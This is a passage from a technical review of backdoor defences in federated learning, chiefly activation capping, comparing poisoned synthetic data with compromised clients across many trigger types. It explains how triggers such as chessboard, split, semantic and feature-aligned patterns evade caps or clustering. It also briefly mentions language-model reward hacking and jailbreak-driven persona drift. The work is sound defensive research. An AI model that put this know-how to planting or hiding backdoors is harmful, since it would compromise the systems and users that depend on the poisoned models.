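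This test also shows why ASR alone can overstate how well a repair works. With MMAC, the network classified 75.73% of the triggered images correctly and still assigned 4.77% to the target class, so it put about a fifth in some other wrong class. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* criticises the original MM-BM experiments for not reporting how many triggered images regained their true class. Bi and Li say the final model should classify triggered inputs correctly, but they too measure only ASR and clean accuracy.

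Capping activations isn't useful in spiking neural networks, because their neurons output only zeros and ones, and the internal charge that makes a neuron fire already has fixed limits. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the neurons' inputs. These inputs depend on weights that can be negative, so the method learns a lower limit as well as an upper one, using a small set of clean, unlabelled data. For triggers that vary from sample to sample, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 8.44% on average. The ASR fell to 2.81% when the method first identified the target class and then applied the limits only to samples assigned to it.

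### Limiting weights instead

Caps limit a neuron's activation but not its weight in a logit. A neuron with an ordinary activation of 1 and a weight of 9 would have the same effect as the strong trigger in the example without reaching its cap.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried limiting the weights. They argue that if most neurons support the correct label, the attacker needs either extreme inputs or extreme weights to override them. After training, their server removes neurons that the clients report as dormant. It then zeroes every weight in the last convolutional layer that is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the layer's mean. This second step needs no images, except to check how much it reduces accuracy.

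On handwritten digits, removing extreme weights alone lowered the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2% in a very small network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not lower the ASR at all in a network with 20 and 50 neurons. Wu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor in the larger network used many redundant neurons with ordinary weights. Activation caps might fail for the same reason.

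They got better results by pruning neurons before removing extreme weights. Pruning alone brought the ASR below 10% in only 5 or 7 of 18 attacks, depending on how the server combined the clients' reports. With both steps, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 8.4%, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.4%. Bi and Li's pruning baseline comes from later work by the same group, but they describe it only as removing the least active neurons. If Bi and Li left out the removal of extreme weights, their comparison omits the part of the defence that is closest to their own.

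### Limits on directions and features

Recent work on language models limits activations along a chosen direction instead of neuron by neuron. If h is a layer's activation vector, v a direction of length 1 and p = v · h the projection of h onto it, a cap at τ replaces h by

h − max(0, p − τ) v

which changes the projection to min(p, τ). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses such caps to discourage models from gaming their tasks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the name "activation capping" for a lower limit, which keeps a model from drifting away from its usual assistant persona when a user tries to talk it into harmful answers.

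Neither method targets backdoors, but a cap on a direction could stop some triggers that get past caps on single neurons. In the earlier four-neuron example, a limit on the sum of C and D would stop the trigger. But choosing the direction is hard, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to pick C + D over the many other combinations.

Thresholds may also fail on data unlike the data used to set them. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English text did not transfer to other languages. Bi and Li similarly rely on thresholds transferring from DALL-E images to the clients' photographs.

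*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses activation limits directly against backdoors. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, breaks a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The defense then clamps these features, using a model without the backdoor as a reference. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the ASR was generally below 10% on two text classification datasets. On a third, it was still up to 28% for some triggers, such as those based on writing style. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the ASR was at most 15.4% in any setting. A federated server whose synthetic data were poisoned from the start has no clean model fine-tuned for its task, though it might have a pretrained model from before the first round.

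## Do the two routes share one signature?

Bi and Li's activation caps weakened backdoors from both routes, but worked much better against poisoned synthetic data than against compromised clients. Bi and Li measured only attack success rates and accuracy, so the claim that both routes share a signature is still an inference from these results and from earlier work on centrally trained models.

### Results for poisoned synthetic data

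Bi and Li trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 50 rounds, with 10 clients in the cross-silo experiments and 100 in the cross-device ones. Local training, distillation and cap adjustment each ran for five iterations per round. In half of the experiments, Bi and Li gave the clients different networks by adding linear layers to ResNet-18.

The attacker added a BadNet patch to 20% of the images in each non-target class, with class 0 ("airplane" in CIFAR-10) as the target. The table shows the ASR without and with caps, in percent, followed by the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points.

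| Setting | Same network: ASR without caps | ASR with caps | Accuracy lost | Different networks: ASR without caps | ASR with caps | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID, cross-silo | 92.67 | 4.68 | 3.14 | 93.36 | 5.98 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, cross-silo | 90.43 | 19.15 | 0.16 | 91.56 | 20.17 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, IID, cross-silo | 88.99 | 8.34 | 4.70 | 89.31 | 9.92 | 3.80 |
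| CIFAR-100, non-IID, cross-silo | 81.61 | 2.47 | 4.60 | 84.19 | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10, IID, cross-device | 96.31 | 11.81 | 4.08 | 96.44 | 16.57 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, cross-device | 92.90 | 19.67 | 1.75 | 92.22 | 23.13 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-100, IID, cross-device | 90.96 | 13.98 | 2.66 | 90.90 | 14.17 | 3.38 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID, cross-device | 89.24 | 8.91 | 2.45 | 89.02 | 9.69 | 1.45 |

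The caps greatly reduced the ASR in every setting, to between 2.47% and 23.13%. Without a defence, the ASR was below 90% in six of the 16 configurations, all on CIFAR-100, although Bi and Li write that it exceeded 90% in all of them. They also report that the caps reduced the ASR to below 15% for IID data and below 20% for non-IID data. This is true for the case they were discussing, in which all clients have the same network, but when clients had different networks the ASR reached 16.57% and 23.13% respectively.

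They conclude that neither the number of clients nor the skew of the data made a significant difference. However, the ASR with caps was higher in the cross-device setting in all eight comparisons, by up to 10.6 points. Skewed data raised it by 7 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 4 to 7 points on CIFAR-100, so averaging over both datasets largely cancels out the effects.

Ordinary mistakes may explain much of the increase on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues, who compared the two routes in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, also tested unattacked cross-silo models. These models assigned 1.96% of triggered images to the target class with IID data and 11.25% with non-IID data. About 9 points of the 14.5-point increase from 4.68% to 19.15% could therefore be unrelated to the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, unattacked models made this mistake less than 1% of the time, so ordinary mistakes explain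 very little of the remaining ASR.

Some of the networks were not very accurate to begin with, so a loss of a few percentage points can be a large share of their correct answers. On IID CIFAR-100 with 100 clients and different networks, accuracy was 21.24% without caps. The caps lowered it by 3.38 points, or about a sixth of the correct answers.

Bi and Li compared the caps with seven other defences, none of which reduced the ASR below 43% in any setting. The figures for all of these defences, including pruning, match those of Li and colleagues, who used 5 and 20 clients for CIFAR-100 instead of 10 and 100. The CIFAR-100 comparison may therefore mix two different systems, but the gap is too wide for this to change the ranking, since the ASR never exceeded 14.17% with the caps on that dataset.

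### Results for compromised clients

Bi and Li tested the client-side route only on CIFAR-10, with ten clients, all with the same network. They compromised two of the ten and tuned the attacks to be strong. Besides BadNet, they used Blend, which mixes a pattern faintly into the image, and SIG, which adds a wave-like pattern of stripes. SIG was originally a clean-label attack, but they labelled all triggered images as the target class.

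| Trigger | Data | ASR without caps | ASR with caps | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | IID | 96.50 | 29.25 | 3.50 |
| BadNet | non-IID | 60.38 | 30.08 | 0.69 |
| Blend | IID | 90.04 | 41.27 | 6.80 |
| Blend | non-IID | 92.36 | 37.36 | 1.43 |
| SIG | IID | 85.42 | 22.43 | 6.36 |
| SIG | non-IID | 73.52 | 36.34 | 2.14 |

The caps cut every ASR by at least half. But an attacker who succeeds with 22% to 41% of triggered images still has a usable backdoor. Accuracy fell by 6.80 points for Blend and 6.36 for SIG on IID data, although Bi and Li describe the loss as minimal.

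Without an attack, the caps lowered accuracy by 1.48 points for IID data and 0.24 for non-IID data, less than in any attacked model with the same kind of data. Perhaps the backdoors shared neurons with ordinary features, so that limiting the backdoors also damaged those features. Bi and Li may also have used different settings for different models. They tuned every defence to keep the loss of accuracy within 10 points and do not say whether they used one setting for all attacks. A real server would have to choose its settings without knowing whether there was an attack.

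### Why did the same trigger respond differently?

BadNet on IID CIFAR-10 with ten clients gives the clearest comparison between the routes. The two backdoors were about equally effective before the caps, and the caps reduced accuracy by about the same amount on both routes. With the caps, ASR was 4.68% on one route and 29.25% on the other. If both backdoors depended equally on abnormally large activations, these rates would probably be closer.

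Chance may account for part of the gap, since Bi and Li give a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues found that caps left an average ASR of 12.2% for one kind of single-colour patch, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. For a patch of random pixels applied to all nine source classes, which is closer to Bi and Li's attack, the average was 1.8% and the standard deviation 0.9 points. A 25-point gap would be surprising if the federated results varied that little.

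The backdoors may also have differed in strength in ways the ASR does not show. A triggered image counts as a success whether the target class wins by a margin of 0.1 or 20. Clients that train on clean data weaken a backdoor from synthetic images in every round, so it may end up with small margins that a slight change can reverse. Two compromised clients that take part in all 50 rounds keep training the trigger into the model, which could produce larger margins.

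This explanation does not fit well with the argument for caps, which attributes large margins partly to the large activations that caps remove. If the client-side backdoor had larger margins and still survived, it must have relied partly on activations below the caps.

The two routes may not have been separate, either. Bi and Li do not say whether they strengthened the client attack by putting triggered images in the server's distillation set, as Li and colleagues did. If they did, their client-side results are for a mixture of the two routes, and the server learned its caps from partly poisoned images in both cases.

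Bi and Li tested the synthetic-data route only with BadNet, so their results don't compare the two routes for Blend or SIG. Blend would be the most useful attack to add because it resisted the caps best when it came from clients. All the networks were variants of ResNet-18, and the clients' extra layers came after the capped part of the network. Bi and Li did not test the caps on text.

### From a lower success rate to large activations

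Bi and Li argue, roughly, that large activations must have caused the backdoor because it stops working when caps remove them. But a cap can also change normal activations, and a change to the network can stop a backdoor for several reasons.

Caps might work as a general form of regularisation, making the network less extreme overall and correcting many kinds of error. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, showed that caps can improve a network that has no backdoor. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, which made the network favour the common classes. Caps fitted to the correct labels of 50 images per class, with a penalty on large margins, raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 73.36% to 80.98%, or to 80.09% without the penalty.

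A similar bias could exist in Bi and Li's system. After poisoning, the target class has 2,800 synthetic CIFAR-10 images and every other class has 800. A network trained on these labels could favour the target class even without the trigger, and caps that corrected this bias might lower the ASR a little.

A second experiment by Wang, Miller and Kesidis makes this explanation less likely. When they chose caps that preserved the original network's logits, as Bi and Li do, accuracy on the same imbalanced data fell slightly, to 72.63%. Across the eight imbalanced settings they tried, accuracy never rose by more than 0.01 points. Removing the bias requires changing the logits of ordinary images, which this method penalises. Bi and Li's method penalises high caps instead of large margins, but it probably would not correct the bias either.

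A more serious possibility is that the caps clip part of the normal range of activations. Caps set slightly too low would also weaken a trigger that works through high but normal values. The loss of clean accuracy shows that Bi and Li's caps affected some ordinary images, but not how much of the fall in ASR came from the same effect.

The faint chessboard trigger in *MM-BD* suggests that a backdoor may need little excess activation, since it raises activations only slightly above their clean values. Caps learned from 20 clean images per class left its ASR at 99.5% when the attack used all nine source classes. With 500 images per class, the average ASR fell to 53.1%, although it varied widely between networks. Caps can thus roughly halve the ASR of a backdoor that hardly has the proposed signature. Bi and Li found a reduction of this size for Blend from compromised clients.

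Some activations may be large for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A patch with sharp edges and strong colours could produce high values in a network that has never been trained on it, because some channels respond to edges. If the backdoor used those channels, capping them would weaken it, but a high value there would not be evidence of a backdoor. Ruling this out requires testing a clean model on the same triggered images.

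The results make it plausible that large activations contribute to both kinds of backdoor. The evidence is stronger for the synthetic-data route, where capping activations removed nearly all of the backdoor in some settings with only a small loss of accuracy. When the backdoor came from compromised clients, the caps left much of it intact, so large activations may be only part of how it works.

### Caps learned from triggered images

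The good results for synthetic data are puzzling because the server learns its caps partly from triggered images, and matching the model's logits on those images should protect the backdoor. Wang, Miller and Kesidis match the logits because they hypothesize that a backdoor does not affect the logits of trigger-free images. That reasoning doesn't apply to the roughly 1,800 triggered images among Bi and Li's 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

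Bi and Li know that some synthetic images may have wrong labels, and they match logits partly to avoid relying on those labels. But once the model has the backdoor, its logits on triggered images also favour the target class.

The limit on lost accuracy creates a second problem, and this one can be checked against the published results. If the server measures accuracy with the false labels, removing the backdoor completely could appear to lower accuracy by 18 points, when the limit is 10. If the uncapped model assigned all 1,800 triggered images to the target class, the server would start to loosen the caps once 1,000 of them had changed class. The ASR on the synthetic images would then still be 44%, or higher if the caps also caused mistakes on clean images. For CIFAR-100, where 1,980 images have the trigger, it would be about 49%.

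Bi and Li report ASRs as low as 4.68% and 2.47% on test images. They do not discuss the conflict, which is inferred here from their formula and their rule for adjusting the caps, so it is unclear how their method avoided it. They may have measured synthetic accuracy with the images' true labels, which an experimenter has but a server under attack does not. If so, their results are better than a real server could expect.

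The adjustment may also have been too slow to protect the backdoor. The server changes the weight on the penalty for high caps by only about 10% per round, so the caps could stay too tight for several rounds after the loss passed 10 points. Or the backdoor may have been stronger on the synthetic images used to train it into the model than on the real photographs in the test set. The caps could then remove it from most photographs while the model still assigned the target label to many synthetic images.

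Simple tests could distinguish these explanations. One could count how many triggered synthetic images still receive the target label with the caps in place, record which labels the server used to measure accuracy, and then learn new caps for the same global model after removing the 1,800 triggered images. If the ASR stayed near 5%, the poisoned images would have done little harm to the defence. If it fell further, the server would have a reason to filter its images before using them.

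### A direct test of the shared signature

There seems to be no published replication of Bi and Li's experiments as of late 2026. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also uses a dataset built by the server to repair the global model after aggregation. Instead of capping the model's activations, this method retrains the model using distillation and contrastive learning, which brings the representations of related examples closer together. Its results therefore can't confirm that the two routes share large activations.

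A direct test would need three global models with the same network, starting parameters and division of data among clients. The first would be clean, the second would have a backdoor from compromised clients, and the third would have the same backdoor from synthetic data. After training, researchers would run clean test photographs from the non-target classes through each model, then run the same photographs with the trigger added. For each photograph, they would record the highest activation in every channel of the four layers that Bi and Li cap. A standard ResNet-18 has 960 channels in these layers.

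The comparison should treat each channel separately. If a channel's limit is its highest value on 1,000 clean photographs, a new clean photograph has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. But with 960 independent channels, about 62% of new clean photographs would exceed at least one channel's limit. A better measure compares how often triggered photographs exceed a given channel's limit with how often a second set of clean photographs does.

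To test whether the high values matter, one would then cap only the channels that the trigger pushes above their limits. As a control, one would cap an equal number of other channels until clean accuracy fell by the same amount. If large activations carry the backdoor, only the first set of caps should lower the ASR much. Repeating the test with Blend and SIG, and with several training runs for each route, would show how much the result depends on the trigger or on chance.

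Bi and Li would be right that the two routes share a signature if the trigger raised some channels far above their clean limits in both backdoored models but not in the clean one, and capping those channels stopped both backdoors. If the clean model also had these high values, that would suggest the patch's appearance causes them. If only the model poisoned through synthetic data had them, that would explain why the caps worked so much better on that route, and the two routes would not share the signature.

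## Which backdoors show large activations and which do not

Activation caps stop most backdoors that use a small patch, but often fail against a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The best evidence on trigger types comes from centrally trained networks, because Bi and Li tested only three triggers, two of them only on the client-side route. Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on activation clipping tested six triggers on CIFAR-10, each with one target class and nine source classes. It compared three methods. MM-BM penalises high caps, MMAC penalises large margins, and MMDF compares the network's margins with and without MMAC's caps. The defender had 50 clean images per class. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

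| Trigger | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 99.41 | 1.49 | 2.21 | 0.09 |
| Blended patch | 95.08 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| Clean-label patch | 94.13 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| Input-specific pattern | 94.26 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 3.37 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.25 | 9.85 | 4.24 | 2.66 |
| Faint chessboard | 99.26 | 81.77 | 26.19 | 0.45 |

The remaining ASR measures activation size only indirectly. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations themselves for just two of these triggers, the visible patch and the chessboard. The small differences among the first four rows also mean little. Clean networks misclassified about 8.6% of ordinary test images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1% of images would receive the target label without a backdoor.

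### Visible and blended patches

The visible patch is a 3-by-3 block of random pixels that replaces part of the image, always in the same place. It covers only 9 of 1,024 pixels but has to outweigh the rest of the image. In a first layer with 3-by-3 filters, it can change a channel's activations at no more than 25 positions. A strong response at those positions is a simple way for the network to carry the trigger's effect forward, and a cap on activations can remove that response.

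The blended patch uses the same block at 20% opacity, so it changes each pixel only a fifth as much. MM-BM still lowered its ASR to 3.45%. The network can probably make up for a fainter pattern with larger weights, as long as the pattern stays in one place.

Wang and colleagues found similar results for other local triggers in *MM-BD*, where they also varied the number of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel trigger kept an ASR of 8% to 9% when the defender had 20 images per class. With 500 images per class, no local trigger kept an ASR above 2.4%. The caps were less effective on other datasets, where the single-pixel trigger kept an ASR of 13.5% on CIFAR-100 and 26.8% on the traffic signs of GTSRB.

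### Clean-label backdoors

Clean-label attacks relabel no images, so the linear argument for a large margin doesn't apply to them. MM-BM still lowered their success rate from 94.13% to 1.79%, about as much as for the ordinary patch, which suggests that they also produce large activations.

The design of the attack may explain this. Its trigger was again a visible 3-by-3 patch, and the attacker had disrupted the ordinary features of the poisoned images. With those features disrupted, the network may have learned to rely heavily on the patch even though the labels were correct.

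The target class's margin was a less reliable sign. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks at each of four poisoning rates. The maximum-margin test detected fewer of the networks as the backdoor became weaker, but the caps on activations worked at every rate.

| Poisoning rate | ASR without caps | Networks detected | ASR with MM-BM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.13 | 10 of 10 | 1.82 |
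| 6% | 88.26 | 8 of 10 | 1.64 |
| 1.5% | 65.13 | 6 of 10 | 1.65 |
| 0.4% | 11.27 | 1 of 10 | 1.68 |

The test detects a backdoor only if the target class stands out from the other nine. A cap only has to reduce the activations that the trigger uses, so it can work even when no class stands out. The result at 65% ASR is the most informative, because the test missed four of the ten networks while there was still a strong backdoor to remove, whereas at the lowest rate the attack had mostly failed.

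### Input-specific patterns and warping

An input-specific backdoor uses a second network to generate a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image is not supposed to work on another. This challenges the overfitting argument, which depends on every poisoned image having the same trigger. Wang and colleagues answer that the patterns still share features and resemble one another in the hidden layers, even when their pixels differ.

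Capping activations with MM-BM left an attack success rate of 1.57% in the 2023 tests but 12.30% in the 2022 tests. The maximum-margin test detected eight of ten networks with input-specific triggers. These results suggest that such triggers can produce large activations, but that the size of the activations varies with the network or how the attacker trains it.

WaNet warps the image slightly without adding a new object or colour, so the network has to detect the trigger from small displacements across the image. This would probably change many activations modestly instead of producing a few very large ones.

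MM-BM left an average ASR of 9.85% for WaNet, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. The standard deviation of clean accuracy after capping was 9.4 points, compared with at most 1.4 for the other triggers. The caps probably failed on a few networks instead of working slightly worse on all of them. With MMAC, the average ASR was 4.24%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Fine-Pruning, which removes the channels that are least active on clean images, gave a very different ranking of the attacks. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR to 0.37% for WaNet and 4.09% for the input-specific trigger, but only to 86.49% for the visible patch. Warping and input-specific triggers may therefore rely more on nearly dormant channels, and the patch more on channels that also respond to clean images, although Fine-Pruning normally includes retraining, which may account for part of the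 difference. Caps can handle both kinds of channel, because a nearly dormant channel can have a cap close to zero.

### The chessboard exception

The chessboard trigger raises every other pixel by 3/255 in all three colours, too little for a person to notice. A simple calculation shows how weak its local effect is. Take a filter with 27 weights, one for each colour of 3 by 3 pixels, and suppose each weight has size 0.3 and the sign that suits the trigger best. A patch that changes all 27 values by 0.5 changes the filter's output by

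27 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4

The chessboard raises at most 15 of the 27 values, so its effect is

15 × 0.3 × 3/255 ≈ 0.05

But the chessboard makes small changes across the whole image, and later layers can add them up. Wang and colleagues propose the same explanation in *MM-BD*, that the network learns to change many neurons moderately. The caps they learned from triggered images support this, because the caps for the chessboard were much closer to those learned from clean images than the caps for the patch were. The chessboard backdoor could work with little more activation than clean images need.

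MM-BM consequently did poorly. In the 2022 tests, extra clean images helped about as much with one source class as with nine. With one source class, increasing the number of images per class from 20 to 500 reduced the ASR from 99.4% to 55.2%. This improvement is surprising, because a larger set of clean images should produce higher normal activations and lead to looser caps. Perhaps the larger set gave the optimisation more steps to lower the caps. The standard deviation of the ASR with 500 images was 40 points, so the caps probably repaired some networks and left others almost unchanged.

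MMAC lowered the chessboard's average ASR to 26.19% in the 2023 tests, but the standard deviation was 36.5 points. With only one source class, the average ASR was 57.96%. MMAC penalises margins, so it can lower the caps on neurons that together favour one class, even if each neuron's activation is normal. Its partial success is therefore not good evidence that the chessboard causes abnormally large activations.

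Bi and Li's Blend trigger kept an ASR of about 40% with caps when it came from compromised clients. This may be a milder case of the same problem, especially if their pattern covered a large part of the image.

### Why comparing two networks helps

MMDF doesn't need the caps to overturn the prediction, only to reduce the margin more than they would on a clean image.

Suppose a chessboard image pushes 300 neurons above their caps by 0.05 each, and each neuron's weight for the target class is 0.5 higher than for the runner-up. In a simple model where these effects add up, the caps reduce the target class's margin by

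300 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 7.5

If the original margin was 10, the target class still wins by 2.5 after capping, so capping alone fails. But if the caps reduce the margins of clean images by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, MMDF flags any reduction above about 3.1. This image's margin fell by 7.5, so MMDF flags it and rules out the target class.

The same calculation shows why activations that each barely exceed the normal range can together be a clear sign of a backdoor. A clean image might push a few neurons above their caps, but it rarely does this to hundreds of neurons that all favour the same class. MMDF detects the combined effect of these neurons without identifying any single abnormal one.

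On CIFAR-10, MMDF lowered the chessboard's ASR to 0.45%. A flagged image can't keep the target label when the uncapped network predicts it, so 0.45% is close to the share of triggered images that MMDF failed to flag. Wang and colleagues report that only 67.35% of chessboard images received their true class, so about a third received a wrong class other than the target.

In a comparison of 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images per attack, the margin reductions of the two groups were clearly separate for the visible patch and the clean-label attack, which used the same kind of patch. They overlapped for the other four triggers. This is consistent with patches leaving the strongest sign, although a change in the margin is not a measurement of activation size.

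Overlap can make MMDF worse than MMAC alone, because MMDF uses the uncapped network's prediction for any image it doesn't flag. For the input-specific trigger, the attack success rate was 3.37% with MMDF and 1.70% with MMAC.

MMDF was also less successful against the chessboard on other datasets, where the defender had only five clean images per class. The average ASR was 6.85% on CIFAR-100 and 17.95% on GTSRB. The GTSRB average is over five networks, with a standard deviation of 31 points. An ASR of about 80% on one network and about 2% on the other four would produce these figures, so the low average may hide that MMDF failed on one network.

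### When every class is a target

In an all-to-all attack, the trigger changes the labels of images from every class, but not always to the same target. In a common version, the model assigns each triggered image to the next class in the list, so a plane is labeled a car and a car is labeled a bird. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) presents an attack that lets the attacker choose a target class for each input.

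The maximum-margin test fails here because it looks for one unusual class, and if all ten classes are targets, none provides a normal value for comparison. The margins can still be abnormal. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues made ten all-to-all attacks, with a different patch for each pair of source and target classes, and compared the margins with those of ten clean networks.

The margins distinguished target classes from ordinary ones with a score of 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, measured while at most 25% of the ordinary classes raised a false alarm. Almost every target class therefore had a larger margin than the classes of a clean network. A federated server would usually have no clean networks for comparison, so it could miss a sign that is present in every class.

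Activation caps don't require one class to stand out from the others. MM-BM lowered the average success rate of these attacks to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%. Bi and Li's caps also treat all classes alike, so having many targets should not by itself let an all-to-all attack get past them.

In the 2023 tests, one trigger had to make the network label images of every class as the next class. This is harder for the network because it has to combine the trigger with what the image shows. After MMAC, the attack success rate was 3.51% for the visible patch, 6.71% for the blended patch and 2.42% for the chessboard. The chessboard rate was much lower than in the attacks with a single target class.

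Wang and colleagues do not explain why the chessboard was so easy to remove in this case. How the attacker relabels images can matter as much as the trigger's appearance. Here, the network could not simply use the pattern to raise one class's logit, and the more complicated response may have been easier for the caps to disrupt. MMDF did worse than MMAC, leaving 9.95%, presumably because it failed to flag some images whose margins changed little.

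### When triggered images resemble clean ones

Clustering defences depend on latent separability, the assumption that triggered and clean images form separate groups in a hidden layer. Attackers can try to remove that separation. Wang and colleagues mention an attack that Doan, Lao and Li designed in 2021 to evade clustering defences.

Separation and size are different properties. Suppose two neurons have typical activations of (6, 1) for the target class and (1, 6) for the source class, and each neuron has a cap of 8. The trigger could move a source image to one of several places:

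| Activations with the trigger | Resembles the target class? | Above a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | yes | no |
| (12, 2) | in direction, but not in size | yes |
| (4, 4) | no | no |

In the first case, a cap low enough to stop the trigger would also reduce the activations of real target images. In the last case, a clustering method might find the triggered images even though caps at 8 would leave their activations unchanged. Knowing that triggered images lie near the target class therefore isn't enough to tell whether their activations are large.

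Most plots of hidden representations also show only the last hidden layer. Bi and Li cap activations in earlier layers too, so their method could still stop a backdoor whose activations look normal in the last hidden layer but are very large where the network first detects the trigger.

### Feature-aligned backdoors in federated learning

Ordinary backdoor training teaches a federated model to give triggered images the target label. The attack in *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses feature alignment instead, training the model to bring the hidden representations of triggered images closer to those of real images of the target class.

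In the main tests, one attacker among 100 clients took part in only about ten rounds. The attack success rate was above 98% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, without a defence and with each of six defences. Those defences inspect or adjust the clients' updates, and none caps activations.

Zhu and colleagues examined the representations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar points close together. The triggered images formed compact clusters far from the clean ones under five older attacks, but formed a cluster next to the target class under feature alignment. The plot shows greater similarity, but its distances and cluster sizes do not reliably measure the original activations.

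One remark in the paper does support Bi and Li's premise. Zhu and colleagues write that the representations of triggered images often contain extreme values, which make alignment difficult. They don't report how large those values are or whether alignment removes them.

Their method for keeping the trigger subtle doesn't necessarily remove them. It uses the distance

s(a, b) = ‖a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b‖₂

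where a represents a clean target image and b represents the same image with the trigger. If b is exactly five times a, this distance is zero. The measure compares direction and ignores size, so it would allow every activation to grow fivefold. The part of the method that aligns other classes with the target does respond to size, so the net effect is unclear without direct measurements.

Alignment worked much less well with an arbitrary trigger than with an optimised one. On CIFAR-10, a fixed pixel pattern reached an ASR of 53.97% and a fixed blended pattern 68.05%. When the attacker optimised the patterns for the current global model, the ASRs rose to 97.90% and 99.91%. A fixed pattern may be hard to disguise as part of the target class, while an optimised pattern can use features the model already associates with that class.

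*BackFed* reports that one attack with optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned the model. If such a trigger produced large activations, they would not necessarily be a sign of a backdoor, because some could also appear in a clean model.

### Semantic and split triggers

A semantic trigger is an object or attribute that could plausibly appear in the scene. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, added sunglasses to faces in a hair-colour classifier and a small blue cap above stop signs in a traffic-sign classifier. Two of the eight clients were malicious. The final attack success rate ranged from 59.8% to 100%, depending on the data, the network and the aggregation method. The experiments covered plain averaging and four robust aggregation or filtering methods, but not activation caps.

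Another two-dimensional plot of the last hidden layer, this time for the hair-colour network, shows that many images with sunglasses overlapped with the target class under the new attack. Images with the same trigger remained more scattered under ordinary backdoor training. This suggests that a realistic trigger isn't enough to make triggered images resemble the target class, and that the training method also matters.

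How well a cap works depends largely on whether the server's clean images include the trigger object. If many of them show sunglasses, the relevant neurons will already have high normal activations, and the server will set their caps high. If none do, the caps may be low enough to weaken the backdoor, but they could also affect ordinary photographs of people wearing sunglasses. Herath and colleagues did not measure activation sizes, so their results can't show which is more likely.

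Attackers can also split a trigger so that each malicious client trains on only one piece. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied what the global model learns from these pieces. They compared split and complete triggers across 875 federated training runs, keeping the attackers the same.

The backdoor did not need all the trigger's pieces to work. In the main experiment, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's attack success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues measured responses to every combination of pieces, but not hidden activations. They tested four defences during aggregation and three ways to repair the finished model, none of which capped activations.

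Activation caps could be less effective against several partly independent triggers than against one. Suppose an attack must add 6 points to the target class's logit, every neuron has a weight of 1 and every activation is capped at 2. If the complete trigger raises one neuron from 0 to 8, the cap limits the increase to 2 points and the attack fails. If each of four pieces of the trigger raises a different neuron from 0 to 2, together they still add 8 points and the attack succeeds. The published results don't show whether real networks spread a trigger's effect across neurons this way, but they make the possibility worth testing.

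Splitting a trigger doesn't always help the attacker. With random participation on CIFAR-10, *BackFed* reports an ASR of 37.8% for a split trigger and 58.2% for a fixed one. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the split trigger's ASR was 0.2% and the fixed one's was 65.2%. Lian and colleagues found that small convolutional networks often failed to learn a split trigger when malicious clients trained only briefly, which may explain this result.

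The position of the pieces also mattered. When Lian and colleagues placed them in the four corners of CIFAR-10 images, the split trigger kept an ASR of 58.4% after a Neural Cleanse repair, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger. Pieces that are far apart may activate different positions or channels, but confirming this would require measuring activations inside the network. *BackFed*'s software can already plot neuron activations, so researchers could use it to compare split, semantic and aligned triggers under the same conditions.

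## Activation signs of backdoors in language models

In large language models, the size of an activation is a poor sign of a backdoor because clean models also have a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Detectors work better when they use the direction of the hidden activations or which parts of the text the model attends to.

Bi and Li's results don't cover backdoors in large language models themselves. On the synthetic-data route, large models only supply the data, and the backdoor ends up in a small classifier such as ResNet-18 or DistilBERT.

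Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, its hidden state. Each layer ℓ adds something to this list:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

The function F_ℓ includes a small feed-forward network and attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. This design is the transformer. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and an activation here means one number in that stream.

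### Enormous activations in clean models

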